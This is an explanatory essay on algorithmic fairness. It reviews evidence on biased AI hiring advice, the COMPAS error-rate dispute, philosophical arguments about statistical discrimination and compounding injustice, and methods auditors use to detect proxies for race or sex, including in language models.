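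Field experiments on AI interviews have so far given clearer evidence on quality than on group gaps. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. That result doesn't show whether the finalists became more or less diverse. The study by Li, Raymond and Bergman discussed earlier, on algorithms that reward exploration, measured both quality and diversity, but it used past records.

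### People who decide with AI advice

Employers and courts often keep a person in charge so that someone can correct the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 participants biased hiring advice to test whether people would correct it. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five applicants for a job. Two qualified applicants were White men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

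The table gives the results for high-status jobs. The last column converts them into selection ratios for whichever group did worse.

| AI advice | Advice that favoured White applicants | Participants who picked more White applicants | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 0.99 |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Recommended only White applicants | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
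| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Recommended only the others | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

Without advice, participants showed no racial preference. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and they resisted extreme bias only a little. Wilson and colleagues report that people favoured the recommended group up to 90% of the time, but this means 90% of participants gave that group two of the three places. The format allowed no selection ratio below 0.5.

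The AI's advice influenced even participants who rated it as poor. When it recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants. But the study used equally good CVs for all the qualified applicants, so participants could follow the advice without choosing someone weaker. A recruiter might resist more if the software passed over someone who was obviously better.

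Overriding an algorithm isn't always an improvement either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who received algorithmic bail recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. A court might gain from human review if it let only those judges override, but it would first have to identify them.

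The Danish recruiters corrected their software more successfully than the hospital doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. It probably helped that the recruiters weren't confined to the software's list. The women's selection ratio was 0.79 for the candidates they contacted from its recommendations and 0.88 for those they found afterwards in their own searches. The doctors mostly reviewed patients the software had already flagged, and they changed the racial mix very little.

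### Consistency, scale and ease of inspection

Two decision makers with the same average gap between groups can still affect people very differently. A fixed scoring model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, whereas a defendant's chance of jail depends partly on which judge hears the case. Consistency can also limit the influence of prejudice. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, racial gaps were much smaller at companies whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting.

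Consistency also makes mistakes harder to escape. Pymetrics reuses most of an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once carries those results into other applications. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four.

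Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to many employers depending on one vendor, the same scale problem that came up in the experiments with ten language models. As evidence, they cite the applications that Kline and colleagues sent, where the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had made their fictitious CVs about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers would tend to reject some of the same people even without shared software. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary agreement about who is qualified.

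*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises another objection. If several firms rank candidates identically but hire one person each in turn, the first firm's hire leaves the pool, so a candidate it passed over can rank top at the second. This objection works for firms competing over a shortlist, but less well for a screening tool like the one from pymetrics, which rejects everyone below a fixed score even after higher-scoring candidates have found jobs.

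The best argument for algorithms may be that they make discrimination easier to detect. A manager can't reliably report whether an applicant's race affected her decision, and she can't judge the same application afresh with only the name changed. An auditor can repeat that test thousands of times with software. Kline and colleagues needed tens of thousands of fictitious applications to measure bias from outside. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 939 past applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But applicants would need to try 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

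Outsiders can inspect a ranking system only if its owner cooperates. Pymetrics did, under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings, which led to the first study to follow one vendor's live hiring decisions across many employers. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited withheld its risk scores, and Meta didn't give Imana and colleagues the baseline it uses in its correction. When an employer refuses access, its software can be as hard to inspect as a manager's intuition.

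To tell whether a ranking system disfavours a group, researchers need data on who the applicants are as well as access to the software. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could choose not to let the company ask. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their sex in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to guess the sex of many job seekers from their first names to find out whether women were at a disadvantage.

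## Can an accurate ranking still be discriminatory?

Bhutta and colleagues found that most of the racial gap in the mortgage rejections they studied came from differences in applicants' recorded finances. Many people think a lender hasn't discriminated if it predicts repayment correctly and treats equal risks equally. Others think it can be wrong to turn people down even when the prediction is right. More data on repayment wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept the same figures.

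### The defence from accuracy

The defence of an accurate ranking has three premises: the ranking predicts an outcome that the decision maker may legitimately care about, it applies one standard to everyone, and any gap between groups reflects a real difference in the outcome. If all three are true, the defender says, the gap already exists in the world and is not a flaw in the ranking.

The hospitals that ranked patients by cost were predicting the wrong outcome, because they wanted to find the sickest. Whether a ranking holds everyone to one standard is harder to check than it looks, because equal scores don't always mean equal risks. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, gives scores from 1 to 10 without taking sex into account. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women with a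 score of 7 in one Florida county reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who detained everyone who scored 7 or higher would therefore jail some women who were no more likely to reoffend than men the judge released.

The premise about real differences can fail even when scores are right on average. Suppose 30% of borrowers in a district default, whatever their race. Half have steady incomes and default 10% of the time, while the other half default 50% of the time. A bank that looks only at the district scores everyone there at 30% risk, and rejects them all if its limit is 20%. Its scores are calibrated, meaning that people with the same score default equally often in every group. But it has rejected reliable borrowers it could have identified by asking about income. If most of the district's residents are Black, this is close to redlining. Corbett-Davies and Goel use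 a similar example to show that calibration doesn't rule out discrimination.

They therefore defend a more demanding procedure, in which the decision maker chooses an outcome that the records measure well, estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible, and applies one cut-off to everyone. The estimate should use race or sex if they make it more accurate, although the law often forbids this.

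The cut-off depends on the harms and benefits of detention. If preventing a violent crime has benefit *b* and detaining someone does harm *c*, then detaining a person with risk *r* has an expected net benefit of *rb* − *c*, which is positive when *r* is above *c*/*b*. If society would accept up to four detentions to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off is 25%. Any other rule that detains the same number of people must jail someone with a lower risk while releasing someone with a higher one. Swapping those two would prevent more crime without jailing more people.

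### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, although the tool doesn't use race. ProPublica followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. Among those who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as White defendants to have been labelled low risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits the resulting argument with starting much of the research on the subject.

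Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Among defendants labelled high risk, Black and White defendants reoffended at about the same rate, so the label meant the same thing for both groups.

Northpointe's and ProPublica's figures were both right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, Northpointe's measure and both of ProPublica's can't all be equal across the groups. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

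### Why the error rates cannot all match

Chouldechova's result follows from an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who don't reoffend who were labelled high risk.
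- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend who were labelled low risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both group A and group B, but half of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B does. The table uses groups of different sizes so that each contains 300 people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 300 |
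| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 195 | 195 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled high risk | 130 | 130 |
| Don't reoffend, in total | 300 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The tool labels 325 people high risk in each group, of whom 195 (60%) reoffend and 130 don't. The 130 people wrongly labeled high risk are 43% of the 300 people in A who don't reoffend, but 19% of the 700 in B. The identity gives the same rates: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 0.43 for A, and 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 0.19 for B.

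Lowering A's false positive rate to 19% would make either the PPV or the FNR unequal between the groups. If the PPV stays at 60%, the tool would miss 72% of the people in A who reoffend, compared with 35% in B. If the FNR stays at 35%, A's PPV would have to rise to 78%, which would require better predictions for A. The "high risk" label would then mean a 78% chance of reoffending in A and a 60% chance in B.

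Suppose COMPAS's high-risk label had been correct equally often for Black and White defendants, and the tool had missed the same share of reoffenders in each group. Given the two groups' reoffending rates in Broward County, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

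These differences can greatly affect people who wouldn't have reoffended. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled high risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If those sentences are two years apart, people in group A who wouldn't have reoffended serve about six months longer, on average, than their counterparts in group B.

### What the theorem leaves open

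The theorem shows that when base rates differ, a tool can't have equal PPVs, FPRs and FNRs across groups unless it never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated, its average can't be the same for reoffenders in both groups and also the same for non-reoffenders in both groups, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Going back to human judgment wouldn't avoid the conflict, because Chouldechova's identity also applies to a judge who sorts defendants into two categories.

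The theorem doesn't establish which measure matters morally. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be evidence of different things for different groups. Lily Hu replies that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for others unless it is perfectly accurate. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

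How a score is used also affects which errors are unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a high false positive rate for Black defendants looks unfair if the label leads to jail, but not if it leads to a helpful programme.

The theorem also takes the base rates as given. Courts mostly learn of reoffending through arrests, so a recorded difference in reoffending may partly reflect a difference in policing. Equality on any one measure also doesn't prove that a system is fair. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) warn in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the textbook that contains *Classification*, that a system can satisfy a statistical criterion and still be blatantly unfair.

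### What equal error rates would cost

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising error rates can hurt the groups it is meant to help. They estimated each Broward defendant's risk of violent reoffending and assumed that the best cut-off for detention was 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates was to use a cut-off of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. The paper assigns these figures to the opposite groups, but its account of who is harmed makes sense only if they are swapped. Courts would then jail White defendants with a 20% risk, although detaining them does more harm than it prevents, and release Black defendants with a 28% risk. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so Corbett-Davies and Goel expect much of the extra crime to fall on Black communities.

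It is less certain whether those communities would be worse off overall. The defendants who go home and their families benefit. The claim of harm depends on the assumption that, for Black communities, preventing one violent crime is worth detaining four people. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify a separate cut-off.

A medical example avoids this difficulty. In a longer paper also called *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) consider screening for diabetes, which affects about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans. If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To test 75% of each group, they would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans.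 Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they needed, and some White Americans would have one that wasn't worth the trouble. Nobody would gain from the change, because the test's benefits and drawbacks both fall on the patient and there are enough tests for everyone.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every possible pair of risk distributions, the best single cut-off gives the groups unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates. A difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that anyone applied a double standard.

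A group's false positive rate can fall even as its treatment gets worse. Suppose the police start arresting members of group A for minor drug offences. They arrest 400 people, the tool labels them all low risk, and none reoffends. Group A now has 700 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate falls from 43% to 19%, the same as B's. But the 130 people wrongly labelled high risk still have that label, and 400 more people have been arrested.

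### When the generalisation is true

These arguments count against equal error rates as a goal, but they don't show that acting on an accurate prediction is always fair. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses group membership because it predicts something they care about, rather than out of prejudice. Car insurers that charge young men more are a standard example. Insurers defend this by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that a premium should match a customer's expected losses, whatever causes them.

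Kassam and Marino (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* that if racism damages Black people's health and they need more expensive treatment as a result, actuarial fairness requires them to pay more for health insurance. Many people who accept higher premiums for young men would reject this even if both predictions were equally accurate, so they must be objecting to something other than inaccuracy.

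Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that the problem is the effect on society. Inequality that follows race can produce self-confirming stereotypes like those in Coate and Loury's model. Friends and neighbours are often of the same race, so one person's setback also reduces other people's chances. An employer that accurately picks the best-prepared applicants adds to this pattern. Eidelson's objection would apply even to an employer that could foresee exactly who would do best and hired them.

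A defender could reply that one employer didn't create the pattern and can't afford to repair it. This is a fair point for a small business, but a weaker one for a government or a bank with millions of customers. It also concerns who should pay, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept much of the principle, allowing that a bank might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Eidelson sees no general need to distort the predictions, since a decision maker can keep the best estimate of risk and move the cut-off.

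Kassam and Marino also reject equal error rates as the main goal. They would judge each use of an algorithm by whether it worsens or reduces racial stratification. They therefore disagree with the defenders of a single cut-off mostly about which consequences count and how often those consequences justify an exception.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that compounding an injustice is a wrong in the decision itself. Someone does this when they take a past wrong, or its direct effects, as a reason to do something that makes the victim still worse off.

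In one of Hellman's cases, Amy's partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately charges her more, and the abuse now costs her money as well. In another, Aliyah lacks the skills that employers want because she went to an unjustly underfunded school. Darnell earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. A lender that replaces income with credit history, health and marital status may not help him, because discrimination can damage those too. The predictions about these people could all be correct, so better data wouldn't answer Hellman's objection.

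An insurer might answer that it will lose customers to rivals if it ignores real risks. Hellman replies that other reasons can outweigh the reason to avoid compounding injustice, and that a law binding every insurer would remove the competitive pressure. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the principle might help only people who fall just short of the cut-off. In a large ranking, that could still be a lot of people, because many applicants score close to it.

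A decision maker also rarely knows why someone has poor skills or a low income. Hellman says the decision maker should act on the best evidence it has, and give less weight to the reason to avoid compounding injustice when injustice is a less likely cause. It is harder to say why the cause should matter so much. An applicant who missed school through illness may be no more to blame than Aliyah, and Hellman leaves open whether people should avoid compounding misfortune too.

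Eidelson rejects Hellman's focus on the history behind one person's disadvantage, and their accounts can lead to different conclusions. A White applicant from Aliyah's school would have the same claim as Aliyah on Hellman's account, but apparently a weaker one on Eidelson's, at least where the relevant pattern is racial.

### The claim to be judged as an individual

Suppose a lender turns down a man who would have repaid, because people with similar records often default. He might complain that the lender judged him by other people's behavior instead of as an individual. Barocas and colleagues describe statistical decision making as a "leap of faith", in which institutions act as if each person will follow the pattern of the group.

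The usual reply is that all prediction generalises from other people. Ten years of prompt payments count in someone's favour only because other people with such records went on to repay. The complaint could still be a demand for more detailed information, but it can't be a demand to avoid generalising altogether. Corbett-Davies and Goel would support the demand for more detail, since the bank in their example could reject good borrowers only by ignoring information that set them apart. But more detailed information may include the person's sex. A woman whom COMPAS scores too high would get a more accurate estimate if the tool used her sex, although many people regard that as the opposite of treating her as an individual.

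More detail also helps only if people can supply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher David Grant that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. A poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to show it. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. A lender could reduce it by looking for new evidence, such as rent payments, but Hellman's example of Darnell suggests that the new evidence may reflect the same injustice.

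Some philosophers argue instead that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon. This works because screening everyone is fairly cheap. The retailer can't interview every applicant, so it has to choose among them, but it could still ignore some differences.

### Why accuracy does not settle whether an input is a proxy

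Chouldechova's identity relates a base rate to three measures of how often predictions are right or wrong, and none of its terms describes a tool's inputs. Two tools could produce every number in the table above even if one used only criminal records and the other also used shopping data that reveal people's group. No test based only on labels and outcomes, including this identity, can distinguish the two tools.

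Corbett-Davies and Goel think the question of proxies is largely moot. Some inputs that correlate strongly with race or sex, such as education in hiring, can be legitimate. And if a court should sometimes consider sex itself to avoid overstating women's risk, there seems little point in banning inputs that stand in for it.

That argument works only for someone who already accepts their defence. On Prince and Schwarcz's definition, using a proxy can be discriminatory because of the accuracy it adds, as it was in the retailer's use of employment gaps.

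## How can an auditor tell whether a ranking relies on proxies?

Suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether the call-centre retailer's formula uses employment gaps, or anything else, as a stand-in for sex. The tests she can run depend on what the retailer lets her see. If she has only a list of who applied and who got an interview, she can only compare the interview rates of men and women. If she can submit invented applications, she can alter one detail and see whether the score changes. Other methods require the data behind the formula, and the most thorough ones require the formula itself.

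### Comparing outcomes by group

The simplest test is the selection ratio, which detects a gap but doesn't explain it. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses a well-known case in which Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their chance of admission was slightly higher than men's after adjusting for department.

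Equal outcomes don't rule out a proxy either. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* describes a bank that disguises redlining. In a simplified version, the bank uses postcodes to tell whether applicants live in a mostly white or a mostly Black area. In the white areas it offers loans to people who want one, and in the Black areas it offers them to people who don't. If half the people in each area want a loan, the bank makes offers to half of each group, so its selection ratio is 1.

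### Changing one detail

The auditor can run a counterfactual audit on invented applications, like the audits of the language models. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the idea to every live decision. The software scores each application twice, once as submitted and once with a list of suspected proxies neutralised, and flags anyone whose result changes. Auditing the retailer's 20,000 applicants would take only 40,000 scorings. Each flag is solid evidence that the listed details affected that person's result, but the audit can't detect a proxy that isn't on the list.

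The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes most audits of this kind as tests of blindness, which check whether the decision maker responds directly to race or sex. In the experiment with Emily's and Lakisha's CVs, both CVs in a pair had the same kind of address, so an employer that ignored names but rejected people by neighbourhood would have passed.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as changing only the group. The chapter describes a study in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. The testers wore similar clothes and memorised the same answers, but dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The researchers didn't try to remove differences in accent, which the chapter defends by arguing that accent is part of how people understand race. Someone auditing a language model faces the same choice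 about dialect, and it can change the result. In Törnberg's experiments, names and dialect gave opposite results on hireability.

### Predicting the group from the inputs

An auditor who has the retailer's data, including each applicant's sex, can look for inputs that reveal sex. Companies also have reason to look, because policymakers may expect them to find and remove strong proxies (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). Lenders now combine expert judgement with improvised statistical checks, and often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, according to research cited in Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026).

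Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, argues that the usual measures, such as correlation, can miss a proxy that affects only a few people. Suppose half the retailer's applicants are women, and 2% of the women and none of the men went to a women's college. Guessing each applicant's sex only from whether they went to one would be right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But every applicant who did is a woman, and a flexible model could treat those women differently.

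Sharma's test therefore looks for the most revealing part of an input:

1. Divide the input's values into regions, such as ten bands of commuting distance.
2. Calculate the share of people in each region who belong to the group.
3. Flag the input if the highest share reaches a threshold *T*.

A fixed threshold would be unfair to small groups. If it were 95%, a region would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma fixes this multiple, *B*, and calculates the threshold from it:

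*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π),

where π is the group's share of the population. With *B* at 19, the threshold is 95% for the large group and 37% for the small one.

The company chooses *B*. Long employment gaps are only three times as common among the women in the retailer's records as among the men, so they would pass with a *B* of 19, even though they affect far more applicants than women's colleges do. Sharma suggests taking reference points from inputs that people already accept, such as credit scores. That gives a consistent standard, but it also carries over any flaws in the existing consensus. The regions also can't be too small, because a region containing just one woman is 100% female.

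This test examines one input at a time. The auditor can also train a model to guess sex from all the inputs together, but with enough inputs the model will nearly always succeed. Neither test shows whether the formula uses the information about sex that the inputs contain.

### Training the model with and without the attribute

If the auditor also has the recorded outcomes, she can test for proxies as Prince and Schwarcz define them. She trains one model without sex and another with it, and checks whether employment gaps lose weight in the second. The lender with two districts would fail this test, because district lost all its weight once the model included each borrower's group.

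According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve similarly defines a proxy as an input that predicts the outcome only through its association with a group. Sharma objects that the same input could then be a proxy in one model and not in another. That seems right if the question is what a particular ranking does, though it is inconvenient for a company that wants a single list of approved variables. A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't test whether the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. Past spending could keep its weight in a model of health costs after race is added and still be a poor guide to who is sick.

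Results also become unstable when a suspected proxy is correlated with a legitimate input. Auditors often use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two inputs are strongly correlated and about equally important, the answer to which one a single trained model relies on more is effectively a coin flip. Its example is income and debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of about 0.85. Two auditors could train the same kind of model on the same data, with different random starting points, and reach opposite conclusions. The paper proposes training many models and combining the results. This makes the finding about the data more reliable, but a lender uses only one model, which may differ from the average.

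### Tracing the causes

An auditor can use a causal graph to answer some questions that she can't answer from the data alone. She draws the causal paths from a protected attribute, such as sex, to the score, and then examines each one. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to judge a path. A sceptical auditor objects to every path from sex to the score unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, one that sex influences in a way she accepts. Department choice at Berkeley might be such a variable. A more permissive auditor accepts every path unless it passes through a variable she has labelled a proxy.

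For a proxy, she then works out what would happen to the score if someone set the proxy's value from outside. Suppose that a formula gives weight λ<sub>P</sub> to a proxy *P* and λ<sub>X</sub> to another input *X*, and that raising *P* by one unit changes *X* by β. Raising *P* by one unit changes the score by

λ<sub>P</sub> + λ<sub>X</sub>β.

Suppose the retailer has already dropped employment gaps from its formula, so λ<sub>P</sub> is 0. If each month out of work lowers an applicant's typing score by half a point, and the formula awards 2 points for each typing point, each month still lowers the applicant's total score by 1 point. A counterfactual audit that edited only the dates on a CV wouldn't detect this effect.

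Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no test based only on the recorded groups, inputs, outcomes and predictions can always determine whether a sceptic would have grounds to object. Two causal stories can produce exactly the same data even when only one contains an objectionable path.

So the auditor has to use outside knowledge, which may be wrong. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that a model that looks fair on the assumed graph can be unfair in use if the graph leaves out a common cause of two variables. The thesis gives methods for calculating how unfair a model could become as the hidden cause gets stronger. An auditor can use these to see how much depends on the graph, but not to determine which graph is correct.

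### Searching inside the model

An auditor who has the ranking formula can search it for proxies instead of guessing which ones to test. Datta and colleagues' algorithm treats the model as a program made of arithmetic and if-then rules, and looks for any part that is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and influential on the result.

1. List every expression in the program, from single conditions such as "the postcode is in this set" up to the whole model. If an expression occurs several times, consider each combination of its occurrences.
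2. Split the program into that component and the remainder, which takes the component's result as an input.
3. Run the component on everyone in a dataset that records the protected attribute, and measure how well its results and the attribute predict each other.
4. Measure the component's influence. Pick two people at random, run the model on the first with the component's result taken from the second, and record how often the decision changes.
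5. Report the component if its association is at least ε and its influence is at least δ, two thresholds that the auditor chooses.
6. Ask a person whether each reported use is acceptable.

If *C* is the component's result and *Z* is the protected attribute, the association is

1 − [H(*C* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *C*)] / H(*C*, *Z*).

H is entropy, which the stratification index in the hiring game is based on, and H(*C* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about *C* that remains once *Z* is known. The result is 0 when *C* and *Z* are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

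This search would flag the bank with the perfect selection ratio. If postcode identifies race exactly and the groups are equal in size, the component that checks for a mostly Black area has an association of 1. Its value differs between two random people half the time, and the decision flips whenever it does, so its influence is 0.5. The decision as a whole has an association of 0, which is why comparing outcomes found nothing. If the bank had favoured a mixture of white and Black postcodes, the search would find nothing, even though the full postcode still reveals race.

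In one test, Datta and colleagues removed sex from a dataset of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict high income. Their search found that the tree first split people by relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". In a smaller example with records of 125 Japanese credit applicants, the whole model's association with sex was 0.005, but the association for its first split, on joblessness, was 0.020. A reviewer might well accept joblessness as a reason to refuse credit.

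Most real proxies score low on this measure. On the figures above, long employment gaps would score about 0.03 and a degree from a women's college about 0.01, so an auditor who set ε at 0.1 would miss both.

The algorithm finds everything that meets its definition, but the definition can miss many weak proxies that are spread across a program and influential only together. Whether something meets the definition also depends on how the program is written, so a company could rewrite the model to hide a proxy. And the number of components can grow exponentially, so the algorithm could not handle large neural networks.

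### Proxies spread across many inputs

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the search to models that add up weighted inputs:

Ŷ = β₁*X*₁ + … + β<sub>n</sub>*X*<sub>n</sub>.

A component is now any sum α₁β₁*X*₁ + … + α<sub>n</sub>β<sub>n</sub>*X*<sub>n</sub> in which each α is between 0 and 1, so it can include all of one input's contribution, 70% of another's and none of a third's. Association is the squared correlation between the component and the protected attribute, and influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of Ŷ.

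There are infinitely many such components, so the algorithm looks for the most influential one whose association is at least ε. This problem can be hard to solve exactly. A simplified version took less than a second in the tests and never misses a proxy, but it raises false alarms because it overstates influence, by a factor of about three or four in one dataset.

Yeom and colleagues tested the method on records from a Chicago police system that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They couldn't see the system itself, so they trained a linear model that reproduced about 80% of the variation in its scores. Components with an association with race of at least 0.03 had an influence of at most 0.11, and those with an association of at least 0.05 had an influence below 0.01. Much of the weak link with race came from gang membership, which the researchers suggested exempting because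 it is a plausible cause of violence. Whether the exemption is reasonable depends partly on how the police decide who belongs to a gang, which the algorithm can't check.

A model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities contained much stronger proxies, even though its 90 inputs excluded race. The best single input had an association of 0.73 with a community's racial make-up. A component that combined 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34, so an auditor who checked inputs one by one would have underestimated the problem. Another component had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied far more than the model's predictions did. Other parts of the model cancelled out most of its effect, so it is debatable whether it should count as proxy use.

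### How much reliance does the evidence support?

Language models are too large for this kind of search, so auditors usually test them by changing details in a prompt. But a change in the answer is hard to interpret if the detail carries real information. A patient's neighbourhood may help predict her health, so a model that ignored it completely could be making a mistake. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, designed an audit that compares how much a model relies on a field with how much it should.

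The researchers invented patients described by numbers with clinical names, so they knew what each number predicted. In the main test, each patient had twelve fields. Eight always contributed to the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, whose values shifted depending on whether the patient belonged to a group that the prompt never mentioned. The model saw 80 example patients with their risk scores, then chose which of two new patients to prioritise.

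In each of 99 pairs of patients, Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's proxy values with the values that patient would have had in the other group, and kept everything else the same. They showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the patient listed first. They measured reliance as the resulting change in the probability of choosing that patient. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression, a simple statistical model, to the same 80 examples and made the same replacements.

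When the proxies predicted nothing, the learner's reliance was zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved by 21 percentage points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 24, Qwen3.7-max by 25 and GPT-5.6 Terra by 29. GPT's answers varied between runs, and two further runs averaged 21 points.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies predictive in steps, until the proxies accounted for about a third of the variation in risk. The learner's reliance on them rose to 23 points, but the models' reliance hardly changed. Across Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen the average slope was 0.05, so when the learner's reliance rose by 20 points, the models' rose by about 1. GPT's repeated runs came closest to following the evidence, with a slope of 0.28. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the learner's was zero, and 21 points when the learner's was 23. An ordinary counterfactual audit would have given almost the same result in both cases, although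 DeepSeek's reliance was unjustified in the first and about right in the second.

The learner had an advantage because it assumed that risk was a weighted sum of the fields and knew how noisy the examples were, while the language models had to work out both. That may explain some of their failure to adjust, but it explains less well why they relied so heavily on fields that predicted nothing.

### Numbers that look like a scale

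One explanation is that the models treat higher numbers as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four bands and labeled them either as levels 1 to 4 or with arbitrary two-letter codes, which identify the same bands without suggesting an order.

| Model | Reliance with levels 1 to 4 | Reliance with codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 |
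| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

All four models relied more on the levels, though DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. A model that treats a higher number as greater need will treat two groups differently whenever the number is higher in one of them, even if it has no information about the groups. Income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores often work this way. An auditor can replace such a scale with codes and check whether the model relies on it less, without retraining the model.

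When the prompt gave no examples, renaming the useless proxies after neighbourhoods and occupations also cut reliance on them by 7 to 21 points. Training may have made the models rely less on such fields, or the models may have treated a high "community health index" as a sign that a patient needed less help. With 80 examples in the prompt, Claude's reliance on the renamed fields went back up from about zero to 19 points. An audit that doesn't use the employer's or hospital's real prompt could therefore miss most of the effect.

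The test on real records used only Claude. Wu and Xiao took hospital records of diabetes patients from 1999 to 2008 and asked which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and source of admission, which have no natural order and which the researchers gave no weight in the correct ranking. Wu and Xiao replaced these with values typical of the other race, Black or white, and Claude's choices moved by 0.2 points on average over 1,200 pairs. Most pairs kept the same categories after the replacement, but the average was still only 0.5 points in the 379 pairs where the categories changed.

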